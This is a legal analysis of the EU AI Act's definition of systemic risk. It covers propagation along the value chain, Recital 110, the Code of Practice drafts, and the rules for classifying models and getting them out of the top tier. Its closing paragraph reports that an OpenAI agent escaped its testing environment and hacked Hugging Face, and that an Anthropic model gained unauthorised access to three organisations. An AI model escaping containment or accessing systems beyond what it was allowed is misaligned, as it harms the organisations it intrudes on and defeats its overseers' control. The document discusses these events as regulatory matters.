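Hacker and colleagues call the spread of risks from a model into products built on it "vertical", and contrast it with the "horizontal" spread among a platform's users, which the DSA addresses. On a social network, someone posts a false cancer cure, other people share it, and the recommendation system shows it to still more people. They all see the same post, so the platform can stop much of the spread by deleting it.

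In the hiring example, nobody shares anything. The employers may never have heard of each other, and the model produces a new score for every applicant, so deleting one unfair score would not prevent the next one.

Horizontal spread alone should not satisfy the definition in Article 3(65). If someone uses a model to make a fake video of a bank's collapse and 20 million people watch it on social media, the video has spread among the platform's users, not through the model's value chain. The risk can still meet the definition's value-chain condition if many products built on the model can make equally convincing videos. In that case, the viral video is good evidence of how much damage one of those products could do.

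Propagation also differs from reach. A chatbot that 50 million people use directly has wide reach but a short value chain, while a model with only 300 business customers can pass a flaw through their products to millions of people.

### "Can be" and "at scale"

The words "can be" mean that a risk only needs the capacity to spread. It can meet this part of the definition before a flaw has turned up in other companies' products, and a provider can't dismiss it just because the model has no business customers yet.

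The Code's recitals call for assessments to cover reasonably foreseeable integrations of the model into other software. Signatories must test the model in a way that matches its expected use, taking into account integrations that are "planned or considered" and relevant ones they know of for similar models. A provider negotiating with a bank should therefore consider, before signing the contract, what the model could do inside the bank's software.

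Ukrow would go further and presume that effects can spread if the definition's other conditions are met. He argues that a strict test would deprive the rules on these models of their practical effect. He is right that the bar should be low, but the Act doesn't contain this presumption. It expressly creates others, such as the one for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a court may be reluctant to add one here. The presumption would also mean that the closing words add very little to the definition.

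A better test is whether the danger is in the model or only in one product. If a bug in the provider's own app exposes users' chat histories, other companies' products don't inherit the bug. If a customer retrains its private copy of a model and makes it unreliable, the problem normally stays with that customer. The definition's closing words can exclude risks like these, though some would fail the specificity requirement anyway.

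"At scale" could refer to the number of links in the chain, the number of people affected or the size of the harm. Grammatically, it describes the propagation, as do the German *in großem Umfang* and the French *à grande échelle*. It therefore doesn't refer to the size of the harm, which the definition covers through severity and the significant impact on the market.

"At scale" most sensibly refers to how widely a risk can spread, whether measured in products, companies or people. The Act sets no minimum for any of these. The number of links in the value chain is a poor measure of scale, because one provider supplying 300 popular apps can spread a risk much more widely than a chain of five companies that each pass a model on to a single customer.

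### One output, an internal model and open weights

**A single output.** Suppose a model falsely tells one user that a local builder has a conviction for fraud. If the error is random and nobody can reproduce it, there is nothing to spread. If every product built on the model repeats the accusation, it can spread widely but would still be very unlikely to have a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues likewise conclude that single discriminatory outputs are not systemic, but they apply their own framework, not the Act's definition.

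A single output can also be catastrophic, for example if it gives a terrorist the missing step for making a nerve agent. One user is enough to cause the disaster, but the risk can still spread if other products built on the model would give the same answer.

Suppose a developer uses a model only inside its own company. If the model just books meeting rooms, its mistakes affect only the company. But if the developer uses it to write security software for 10,000 customers, and reviewers miss a weakness the model introduces, that weakness reaches all those customers, although none of them has ever used the model. This probably counts as propagation, at least if the risk is what has to spread, because Article 3(65) doesn't require the model itself to move along the chain. The model itself could also spread if thieves copied it and passed it on.

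The Code defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, which supports considering internal use. Whether the Act's duties apply to a model that the developer never places on the market is a separate question.

**Openly released weights.** A provider that offers a model through an API keeps it on its own servers, so it can repair the model or cut off a dangerous customer. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and upload the altered version elsewhere. The provider can't retrieve those copies, even if it deletes its own download page. If a risk comes from what the published model can do, it is hard to deny that the risk can spread, even if few people have downloaded the model so far.

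Open release makes mistakes harder to correct, but it doesn't make every risk systemic, because the other conditions still apply. The Code lists release strategies and vulnerability to the removal of safeguards among the possible sources of systemic risk.

### The Code's six contributing characteristics

Appendix 1.2.2 of the Code lists six characteristics that can help a provider decide whether a risk is systemic. The table applies them to the biased hiring model and to an openly released model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

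| Characteristic | Meaning in the Code | Biased hiring model | Open hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | grows with the model's capabilities or emerges at the frontier | unclear | yes |
| Reach-dependent | grows with the model's reach | yes | partly, since one attacker may be enough |
| High velocity | can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than mitigations | no, the harm builds up over years | yes, attacks can come before repairs |
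| Compounding or cascading | can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | weakly | yes, a power cut can shut down hospitals |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | causes lasting changes that are very hard or impossible to undo | partly | yes, nobody can recall the weights |
| Asymmetric impact | a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | no | yes |

The first entry for the hiring model is "unclear" because Hacker and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether more advanced models are more biased. Some research suggests training can reduce explicit bias in larger models, while other research finds that implicit bias grows with size. Hacker and colleagues take a stricter view of reversibility than the table does, arguing that an apology or an updated model can't undo the effects of systematic exclusion.

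These characteristics only "inform" the identification of systemic risks, and the Code sets no weights or minimum number for them. A slow-moving risk can therefore be systemic, and the hiring model's weak match with the characteristics in the table doesn't rule out systemic risk. But a risk with all six is not systemic under the Code if it lacks any of the three essential characteristics, such as a significant impact on the Union market.

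Signatories need this analysis mainly for risks they identify themselves. The Code always treats large-scale cyberattacks as systemic, so a signatory can't remove the hacking model's main danger from its list by arguing that such attacks would be slow or easy to reverse.

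## How much weight do Recital 110's examples carry?

Article 3(65) lists the interests that a systemic risk can harm but gives no examples of such risks. Recital 110 gives more than a dozen, from nuclear weapons to biased content. Companies and campaigners both relied on the recital while independent experts were writing the Code of Practice, because the experts had to decide which risks signatories must always treat as systemic.

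### What the recital contains

Recital 110, which Uuk and colleagues reproduce in full, opens with a list of systemic risks, which "include, but are not limited to" harm connected with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. The list also includes harm to democratic processes, public security and economic security, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

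The recital then lists factors that raise or lower the risk: misuse, the model's reliability, fairness and security, its autonomy, its access to tools, how its provider releases it and how easily someone can remove its guardrails. None of these is a risk by itself. Autonomy, for example, is harmless in a model that sorts photos. A model that can run commands on a computer is more dangerous than the same model when it can only describe a cyberattack, so a provider that gives an old model new tools can't just reuse the old assessment.

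The recital ends with concerns that "international approaches" had already identified:

- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that don't follow human intent;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including lower barriers to making weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- interaction and tool use, such as a model's control of physical systems;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
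- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and harm to privacy;
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community.

This ending copies almost word for word from the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, which the G7 countries published in October 2023. Several items go back to promises that seven American AI companies made to the White House in July 2023.

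The negotiators copied these concerns from the G7's code, which listed subjects that deserved developers' attention and did not require a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The list is therefore poor evidence of what the negotiators meant by that phrase. The recital's opening examples are better evidence because they use the definition's phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects".

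### What a recital can do

The Court of Justice stated in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but can't itself be a rule.

Two farming cases show the limits of a recital's legal weight. In the European Court of Justice's *Criminal proceedings against Gunnar Nilsson, Per Olov Hagelgren and Solweig Arrborn* (1998), three Swedes faced charges over the insemination of four cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed whose calves are often hard to deliver. An EU directive prevented member states from banning the semen of bulls that another state had accepted. The Swedish court asked whether the directive's preamble left room for national exceptions. The Court said no, because a preamble "has no binding legal force" and can't justify departing from the directive's provisions.

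The other case is the European Court of Justice's *Deutsches Milch-Kontor GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2005). A German company exported cheese to Yugoslavia in 1990 and received an EU export refund. Five years later, customs officials demanded the money back because the cheese was meant for processing. A recital said that the refunds were calculated for cheese that people would eat directly, but the rules themselves did not exclude cheese for processing. The Court held that nobody can use a recital to interpret a provision "in a manner clearly contrary" to its wording. The company could keep its refund if the cheese fitted one of the listed product codes.

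Recital 110 therefore can't remove any of the conditions in Article 3(65). It can help a court choose between two possible meanings of the text, which matters here because "specific to" is ambiguous.

### Listed and unlisted risks

A risk listed in Recital 110 is systemic only if it also meets the definition, which requires a significant impact on the Union market and the ability to spread at scale. Read literally, the recital would cover any foreseeable negative effect on democratic processes, including a chatbot that tells one voter the wrong closing time for a polling station, but that error is too small to meet the definition. Similarly, a model that reveals which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed does not pose a systemic chemical risk, because the same information is printed on the bottles.

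A risk that is not on the list can still be systemic, because the recital says systemic risks are "not limited to" its examples. For instance, the recital never mentions concentration of power, but a model that could do the work of most of a country's civil servants could let a small group govern without relying on people who might refuse an illegal order. That risk could meet every part of the definition.

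The examples help most where the definition is vague and nothing in it suggests a different reading. For instance, the recital's reference to a chain reaction affecting "an entire city" suggests that a disaster's impact can be "significant" even if it is confined to one city.

The examples also count against any interpretation that excludes most of them, because legislators are unlikely to illustrate a definition with things it doesn't cover. Under the category reading of the specificity requirement, perhaps only loss of control and self-replication would qualify. The level reading is much less suspect. It covers risks that are markedly higher in the most advanced models, which includes most of the examples, such as major accidents, cyberattacks and weapons. The main doubts concern bias, ordinary false content and some harm to privacy.

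### Discriminatory content

Discrimination is the hardest case because weaker models discriminate too. Yet the recital lists discriminatory content among its examples, fairness among its factors, and "harmful bias and discrimination" among the international concerns.

Under *Nilsson* and *Milch-Kontor*, the recital cannot widen the article, so discriminatory content is a systemic risk only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

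A better argument is that the recital shows the specificity requirement is as loose as the presence reading makes it, so that a risk only has to stem from something the best models can do. The words "specific to" can just about mean this, so the Court's rule on recitals doesn't forbid it. But the examples also fit the stricter level reading, because each subject on the list includes some risks that can pass its test.

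Recital 110's examples are most likely subject areas, so a risk within one of them still has to meet the definition's conditions. A court seems about 80% likely to read the recital this way.

Under this interpretation, the answer depends on the particular risk. A small, old model can write a racist joke as well as a frontier model, so this risk fails. A frontier model might run thousands of fake accounts, work out what each reader resents, and send each of them hateful messages for months. This takes planning and persuasion skills that weaker models lack, so the risk could pass.

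Automated decisions are less clear. *EU AI Act* (2024), comments from Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, gives the example of systems marketed as able to summarise a person's entire history and legal situation well enough to assign benefits. Suppose an older model and a frontier model both wrongly reject an extra 2% of disabled claimants. Agencies use the older model for only 5,000 of these claimants a year, because it handles long files poorly, but use the frontier model for 500,000. The older model then causes 100 extra wrongful rejections a year and the frontier model causes 10,000, although they are equally biased.

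A provider would reply that the difference comes from reach rather than capability. That seems wrong if agencies use the frontier model widely because it is more capable, but it would be right if they chose it because it was cheaper.

The evidence on whether bias grows with capability is mixed, but *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, cites research showing that larger models could become more prejudiced against African-American English even as they got better at understanding it. This is the sort of evidence the stricter test requires, although someone would have to check whether the same thing happens with dialects spoken in Europe.

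### How six risks became four

The Code was meant to help establish a taxonomy of systemic risks (Recital 116), so its drafters had to turn Recital 110's loose collection of examples into something companies could use. The table lists the risks specified in each version of the Code for signatories to treat as systemic.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
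|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyber offence | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Loss of control | yes | yes, as "loss of human oversight" | yes | yes |
| Manipulation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Large-scale discrimination | yes | yes | no | no |
| Automated AI research | yes | part of loss of human oversight | part of loss of control | part of loss of control |

The first draft left room for other risks, such as risks to public health, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Its broad category of manipulation included large-scale misinformation, loss of trust in the media and "oversimplification of knowledge", according to another law firm, Perkins Coie.

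Hugging Face objected that the list favoured remote dangers and omitted two of Recital 110's own examples, major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. It compared these to the 2024 worldwide computer outage caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. AI-written code could fail similarly, without any attacker. Hugging Face also complained that the drafters had borrowed their categories from the largest developers' safety policies, which would make it harder for smaller companies and outsiders to take part.

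The point about accidents is good. The complaint about remote dangers is weaker, because models have become much more capable since December 2024, and a provider has to consider what its next model might do. Hugging Face was right, though, that automated AI research is not itself a harm, and the second draft stopped listing it separately.

CDT (2024) had a different complaint about the first draft, which covered only discrimination that was both large-scale and illegal. It feared that "large-scale" would make small minorities a lower priority, and that companies would exploit uncertainty about how anti-discrimination law applies to AI. The drafters could hardly have dropped scale, since Article 3(65) requires it, but they could have measured it differently, for example as a share of the affected group. A model that shuts nearly all of a minority of 30,000 people out of jobs does severe harm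 to that group even though the total is small. CDT's objection to "illegal" was stronger, because the definition refers to negative effects on rights, not to breaches of the law.

### Thirteen categories from the literature

Eight days after the first draft, Uuk and colleagues published a much longer list. They searched three databases and found 1,781 English-language documents. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts and settled disagreements by discussion, which left 86 documents. The team derived 13 categories of risk from these documents and also identified 50 sources of risk.

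The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The list is alphabetical, so its order doesn't indicate importance.

The review shows how much the first draft had left out, but it is weak evidence of what the Act covers. Uuk and colleagues took "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks to society, which leaves out the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. They also used the Act's examples when choosing their search terms, so the overlap with Recital 110 is partly a result of how they searched. One of their categories, governance, is the difficulty of regulating AI, which a provider could do little to test for in a model.

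In their view, systemic risks tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source. This is awkward for the Code, because every version of it includes CBRN attacks and cyberattacks, which are usually sudden.

### Why the drafters removed discrimination

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept discrimination on the main list and added a separate list of risks that signatories had to consider, including major accidents, privacy infringements and dependence on a small number of models. It said the drafters had chosen risks by considering the elements of Article 3(65), whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, and whether a model's provider could assess it. The last consideration is sensible for a code that companies have to follow, but it is not part of the law, so a risk can be systemic even if nobody knows how to measure it.

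The second draft's description of discrimination attributed the risk to "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies, which the draft distinguished from its capabilities. Article 3(65) refers only to capabilities, which helps explain why the description was later removed.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". Signatories had to select a risk from this list only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters made the change because they had narrowed the main list to risks that met the specificity requirement, and because they thought other parts of the AI Act, or laws such as the GDPR, the DSA and the DMA, dealt better with some of the rest. They stressed that they still considered those risks serious.

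They also kept a process for adding other risks because they did not want to fix too small a set while so much was uncertain.

The first reason is defensible, even if loss of control also depends on propensities such as a tendency to deceive. Advanced capabilities matter much more to loss of control than to discrimination, because a weak model that tries to escape human control will usually fail, while a biased model can discriminate even if it is weak.

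The second reason has no basis in Article 3(65), which makes no exception for risks that other laws cover. Cyber offence stayed on the list even though hacking a power station is already a crime throughout the EU.

CDT also argued that the other laws leave large gaps:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, and many systems that contain a powerful model are not high-risk.
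- The maker of a high-risk system has to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information, which may not help if the bias is in someone else's model.
- Not every provider of a powerful model runs a platform or search engine large enough for the DSA's risk-assessment duties.
- The DMA does not require gatekeepers to assess risks to fundamental rights.
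- It is still unclear how far the GDPR applies to AI models themselves.

This criticism is largely convincing, and it has become stronger since legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026. The drafters' position has some merit, because an employer or the maker of a hiring tool often knows more about the applicants than the model's provider does, but neither can retrain the model.

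CDT's legal argument is less persuasive. CDT objected that the draft set two tests: the model had to qualify, and the risk then had to be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. It wanted the drafters to look at the scale of the impact instead. But the second test comes from Article 3(65), so the drafters couldn't drop it. CDT also pointed out that providers must report serious incidents involving breaches of fundamental rights. This shows that the Act protects rights at the level of models, which the third draft did not contradict, but not that every risk to rights is systemic.

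The choice of list had practical consequences. Under the third draft, signatories had to define risk tiers (the levels they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable) only for the four main risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that a provider had identified. Civil society groups warned in a joint letter (CDT, 2025) that providers could also refuse to give European developers information about optional risks that the providers had not selected.

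### What the final Code left out

The final version kept the same four risks, which Appendix 1.4 calls "specified systemic risks". Thirteen experts wrote that version with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

| Example in Recital 110 | Place in Appendix 1.4 |
|---|---|
| CBRN risks | specified |
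| Offensive cyber capabilities | specified |
| Loss of control, self-replication | specified, as loss of control |
| Harm to democratic processes | covered if it comes from manipulation |
| Disinformation and other false content | covered if it is part of strategic manipulation |
| Disruption of critical sectors | covered if it comes from a cyberattack |
| Major accidents | covered if they involve CBRN materials or loss of control |
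| Discriminatory content, harmful bias | not specified, except where manipulation exploits protected characteristics |
| Harm to privacy | not specified |

The four risks cover most of the recital's examples when someone attacks or manipulates people, or when a model escapes control. They mostly don't cover the same harms when they result from ordinary use, for example when a model invents medical facts or writes faulty code for a railway.

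Critics did win some changes. The third draft offered non-discrimination, privacy and major accidents for "potential consideration", while the European Commission's final text requires signatories to draw on these examples when they identify further risks. The final text also adds capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to its list of capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. This addition makes it harder for a company to argue that harm to rights comes only from a model's tendencies, not its capabilities.

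Providers that haven't signed the Code have to work from Article 3(65) and Recital 110 instead of the Code's list of four systemic risks. Recital 110 mentions both discrimination and cyberattacks without ranking one above the other.

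## Does the definition decide which models are covered, or which risks must be assessed?

The definition determines which risks a provider has to assess. It has much less effect on which models the rules cover, because a model normally enters the top tier through its capabilities, before anyone asks whether it poses a risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65). The definition affects coverage mainly when a provider tries to have its model removed from that tier.

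### How a model enters the top tier

Article 51(1), which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* copies from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as a model with systemic risk. Under point (a), a model is classified this way if it has high-impact capabilities. Under point (b), the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who help it enforce the rules.

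Point (a) applies automatically. According to paragraph 27 of the European Commission's guidelines, a provider has the extra duties from the moment its model meets either condition. A provider can therefore have these duties for a model the Commission doesn't know about.

Comparing every new model with the best ones would take a lot of work, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run (the long first stage, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data) as part of the same model's lifecycle, so later training counts towards the total. If pre-training takes 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and later training takes another 0.2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

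The presumption works in only one direction, so a model below 10^25 FLOP that matches the best models still falls under point (a). But the guidelines tie the duty to notify the Commission to the presumption, which currently depends on compute or on a large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. On that reading, the provider of an unusually efficient model would have every duty in Article 55 but would not have to notify the Commission. This gap will matter more as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less compute.

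Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of when it "becomes known" that it will. Companies reserve computing power long before they use it, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before pre-training begins. A company may therefore have to notify the Commission of a model it hasn't trained yet.

The Commission can also designate a model because its provider didn't notify it as required. The duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met point (a), and the provider risks a fine for failing to notify. After a designation under Annex XIII, the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

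### How a provider finds the risks

Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, the definition applies in full. To meet its duties under Article 55, the provider has to assess each candidate risk for specificity, market impact and propagation.

Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice turns this duty into a procedure. The four specified risks go straight onto the list. For all others, a signatory has to:

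1. compile the risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, starting from the five types in Appendix 1.1;
2. analyse their nature and their sources;
3. decide on that basis which of them are systemic.

A provider worried about false medical advice would list it under public health, then study how the advice might spread and whether the most advanced models make the problem worse. If weaker models give equally bad advice just as often, the provider would probably drop the risk at that last step. For each risk it keeps, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

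When compiling the first list, the signatory must take into account relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. The AI Office can therefore get a risk considered by writing to the signatory, but the signatory still decides whether the risk is systemic.

This analysis does not apply to the specified risks. A signatory whose model is very poor at chemistry must still assess the risk from chemical weapons, though it will presumably find that risk to be low. This fits the view that which risks are systemic depends on frontier models as a class, while each provider measures how strongly its own model poses them.

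Hacker and colleagues argue that this indirect route leaves it uncertain whether providers and the AI Office will in practice consider risks such as discrimination and hallucinations, and that the Code clearly focuses on the four specified risks. The Commission has since given a mild signal that other risks matter too. Its press release on the start of enforcement, copied in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists the four specified risks and "threats to fundamental rights" as examples of the large-scale harms that providers must address. A press release can't amend the Code, but a provider that considers only the four specified risks is likely to face questions.

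### Does a model have to pose a systemic risk to be in the tier?

The name suggests that it does. It would be odd to call something a model "with systemic risk" if it posed none.

The European Commission treats either condition in Article 51(1) as enough to classify a model as one with systemic risk. Paragraph 26 of its guidelines lists the conditions as high-impact capabilities and designation, and doesn't add the definition of systemic risk as a further test. On this view, nobody has to check for a significant market impact or propagation along the value chain before a model is classified.

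Hacker and colleagues disagree. They accept that the wording seems to support the Commission "at first glance", but argue from the Act's purpose and structure that high-impact capabilities are "necessary but not sufficient", and that a model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they say, any of the most advanced models would count as systemically risky, even if near-perfect guardrails kept it from causing systemic harm.

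Article 52(2) is the best support for this view. It lets a provider argue that its model, although it meets the condition in point (a), "exceptionally" poses no systemic risks and "therefore should not be classified" as a model with systemic risk. The word "therefore" makes the classification depend on the risk. The argument could also succeed only if a model can have high-impact capabilities without posing systemic risk, which implies that capabilities alone don't decide the classification.

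The definition of systemic risk is missing from Article 51 because Article 52(2) makes the absence of systemic risk a defence, which the provider has to raise. If a model had to present systemic risk before it was covered, there would be little need for a special procedure to let it out "exceptionally" after it had met the condition for classification. Recital 111 supports this reading, since it says that a model with high-impact capabilities should be considered to present systemic risks.

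The guidelines are therefore probably right about entry (about 85%). Hacker and colleagues are right that the definition is decisive if a provider invokes it, but the "necessary" half of their formula is more doubtful, because point (b) expressly lets the Commission designate a model based on its impact.

The disagreement matters most for a provider that never notified the Commission. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, decides that the model is harmless and doesn't notify. The Commission later wants to fine it for ignoring Article 55. If systemic risk is a condition for being covered, the company can argue that the model never posed any, so the duties never applied. If the absence of systemic risk is only a defence under Article 52(2), as the Commission reads it, the company should have raised it with its notification, and it owed the duties all along. The Commission's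 reading gives companies a good reason to notify, which is important because the system relies on self-reporting.

### How a provider can get its model out

Under Article 52(2), a provider can argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but does not pose systemic risks. The European Commission recognises both arguments in its FAQ, describing the second as a lack of systemic risks "for other reasons".

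Most providers will prefer to argue about capabilities, because they can cite benchmarks as evidence. Under the guidelines, they should submit actual or forecast benchmark results with their notification. The European Commission also "strongly" advises them to include any other information relevant to capabilities, such as the number of parameters, the training data and methods, the tools the model is expected to use, and how much text it can handle at once. When judging whether the model is among the most advanced, the Commission considers how far its training compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP starts with a stronger case than one at 9 × 10^25.

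The provider must produce this evidence. Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", while paragraph 37 of the guidelines requires arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The word "manifestly" matches the test in the Digital Markets Act for companies that dispute their gatekeeper status, but it isn't in Article 52(2). A provider that lost narrowly could reasonably ask the General Court to apply the lower standard.

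It is much harder for a provider to argue that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk, because the provider has to rule out every risk that could meet the definition, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A frontier model that is weak at biology may still be excellent at hacking, and one that is weak at both may still be very persuasive. It is difficult to think of a real model for which the argument would succeed.

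Paragraph 40 of the Commission's guidelines rejects the argument that safeguards take a model out of the systemic-risk category, whether the provider has already put them in place or only plans to. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how its provider deals with them under Article 55.

This is the right rule. A chemical plant with sprinklers is still a fire hazard, and if installing sprinklers exempted it from the fire code, nobody could make the owner maintain them. An AI company could promise strong safeguards, leave the tier and then weaken them. Article 55 would also no longer require it to protect the model from thieves, who could strip the safeguards out. The near-perfect guardrails in Hacker and colleagues' example are therefore a poor reason to keep a model out of the tier, although their broader argument doesn't depend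 on that example.

The line between a mitigation and a characteristic of the model is less clear. If a company trains its model on virology and then trains it to refuse dangerous questions, the refusals are a mitigation. If the company leaves virology out of the training data, the model may lack the capability. The guidelines list "data curation" among the information that bears on capabilities. The distinction makes sense because a clever user can often get around a refusal but can't easily extract knowledge the model never had.

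Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. The duties continue to apply during this process. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but not retroactively. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the decision turns out to have relied on seriously wrong or incomplete information. Even after accepting the arguments, the Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII.

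### A model trained with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

On 1 March, a company works out that its next model will take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. This is more than twice the threshold, so the company has until 15 March to notify the Commission. It cannot test the model yet, but it can forecast the model's scores from smaller models that it trained in the same way. All figures in the table are invented.

| | Planned model | Leading models |
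|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Science questions | 51% (forecast) | 88–92% |
| Programming tasks | 34% (forecast) | 79–85% |
| Finding software flaws | 22% (forecast) | 70–76% |

The company has a good case. Its compute exceeds the legal threshold, but the leaders used about 22 times as much, so 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is poor evidence that a model is among the most advanced. The model's forecast scores are also far below the leaders' on every test. The Commission would want to know how reliable the company's earlier forecasts were, and should probably accept the arguments if those forecasts were accurate.

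The company may have to do much of the preparation for a status that its model soon loses, because neither Article 52 nor the guidelines give the Commission a deadline for deciding on the company's arguments. Suppose training runs at a steady pace from 1 April to the end of June and the Commission accepts the arguments on 1 June. The model passes 10^25 FLOP around 10 May, so on the Commission's view the company has the Article 55 duties for about three weeks. If the company has signed the European Commission's Code and notified on the last permitted day, it has to confirm its safety and security framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risks, by 12 April.

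If the company had trained the model heavily on security work, the forecast for finding software flaws might be 74%, with the other scores unchanged. The model would still be mediocre overall, and the test in the guidelines is whether it is "amongst the most advanced models", which sounds like an overall ranking. But Article 3(64) refers to capabilities that match those of the best models, and this model would have a dangerous one. The Commission would therefore have good grounds to reject the arguments.

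Forecasts can also turn out wrong. If the Commission accepts the original figures and the finished model then scores 80% on programming, the company has to notify again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

### A model designated for its impact alone

A chatbot with ordinary capabilities could have 60 million users in the EU and give them slightly slanted answers about politics. If the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk because its impact was equivalent to that of the most advanced models, its provider would have to assess systemic risks. But Article 3(65) defines these as risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which the chatbot wouldn't have.

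The Act doesn't resolve this. The table sets out five possible answers.

| Answer | What the provider assesses | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Empty duty | nothing, though it still reports incidents and protects the model | makes the designation nearly pointless |
| Frontier risks | whatever is systemic for frontier models as a class | probably misses the slanted answers |
| Equivalent risks | the risks that led to the designation | departs from the words of Article 3(65) |
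| Presence reading | any risk from a capability that the best models also have | makes the specificity requirement almost meaningless for every model |
| No such designation | nothing, because the Commission can't designate for impact alone | deletes "or an impact" from Article 51(1)(b) |

The most literal reading leaves the provider with no systemic risks to assess, and is the least plausible. Courts try to avoid readings that deprive a provision of practical effect, and this one would do so for two of the four extra duties, since adversarial testing also aims at systemic risks. If the Commission designated a model, its provider's only remaining extra duties would be cybersecurity and incident reporting.

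The European Commission can probably designate a model for its impact as well as for its capabilities. Point (b) of the adopted Act covers "capabilities or an impact", the Commission's guidelines repeat both terms, and a court is unlikely to strike out "or an impact" because the drafting was rushed. The opposing view has a better basis than it seems, because "impact" once referred to a reach test that the negotiators deleted, and the word may have survived by mistake.

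Assessing frontier risks at least gives the provider something to assess, and the plural "models" in Article 3(65) allows it, but the assessment would cover the wrong risks. The provider would check whether a mediocre chatbot could help build a nerve agent and could ignore the political slant that led to the designation. The Code would produce roughly this result. Measure 2.1 would put the four specified risks on the provider's list, including manipulation, which might cover deliberate slanting. An accidental bias would be added only if it passed the Code's own specificity test, which it probably wouldn't.

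The equivalent-risks answer fits the purpose of designation best. If the Act treats an equivalent impact as a reason to put a model in the tier, it makes sense to treat the risks behind that impact as systemic too. A court that wanted Article 51(1)(b) to work would probably choose this answer (perhaps a 55% chance). The serious objection is that a company should be able to tell from the law what it can be fined for, and under this answer it would have to read an unwritten exception into "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

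The Commission could reduce the problem by naming the relevant risks in each designation decision. The provider would then know what to assess, and could challenge the decision in court before facing a fine. In the meantime, a cautious provider would assess both the frontier risks and the risks that led to the designation.

Under Article 52(5), a designated provider can ask the Commission to reassess after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The argument that an ordinary chatbot can't pose a systemic risk at all isn't new, because it could already have been made on the day of the designation. The provider would have to take that argument to the General Court within the time limit of about two months.

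Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the rules on which models are covered, which would resolve this puzzle. A biased chatbot could then pose a systemic risk because of its effects, and legislators could decide separately whether its provider should have to address that risk.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have checked for themselves whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk.

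Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, didn't name the recipients. She told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that they included some developers of the most advanced models but not every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some providers. The questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and how companies monitor the use of their models. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, which don't depend on systemic risk.

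The next round concerned specific accidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that, over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

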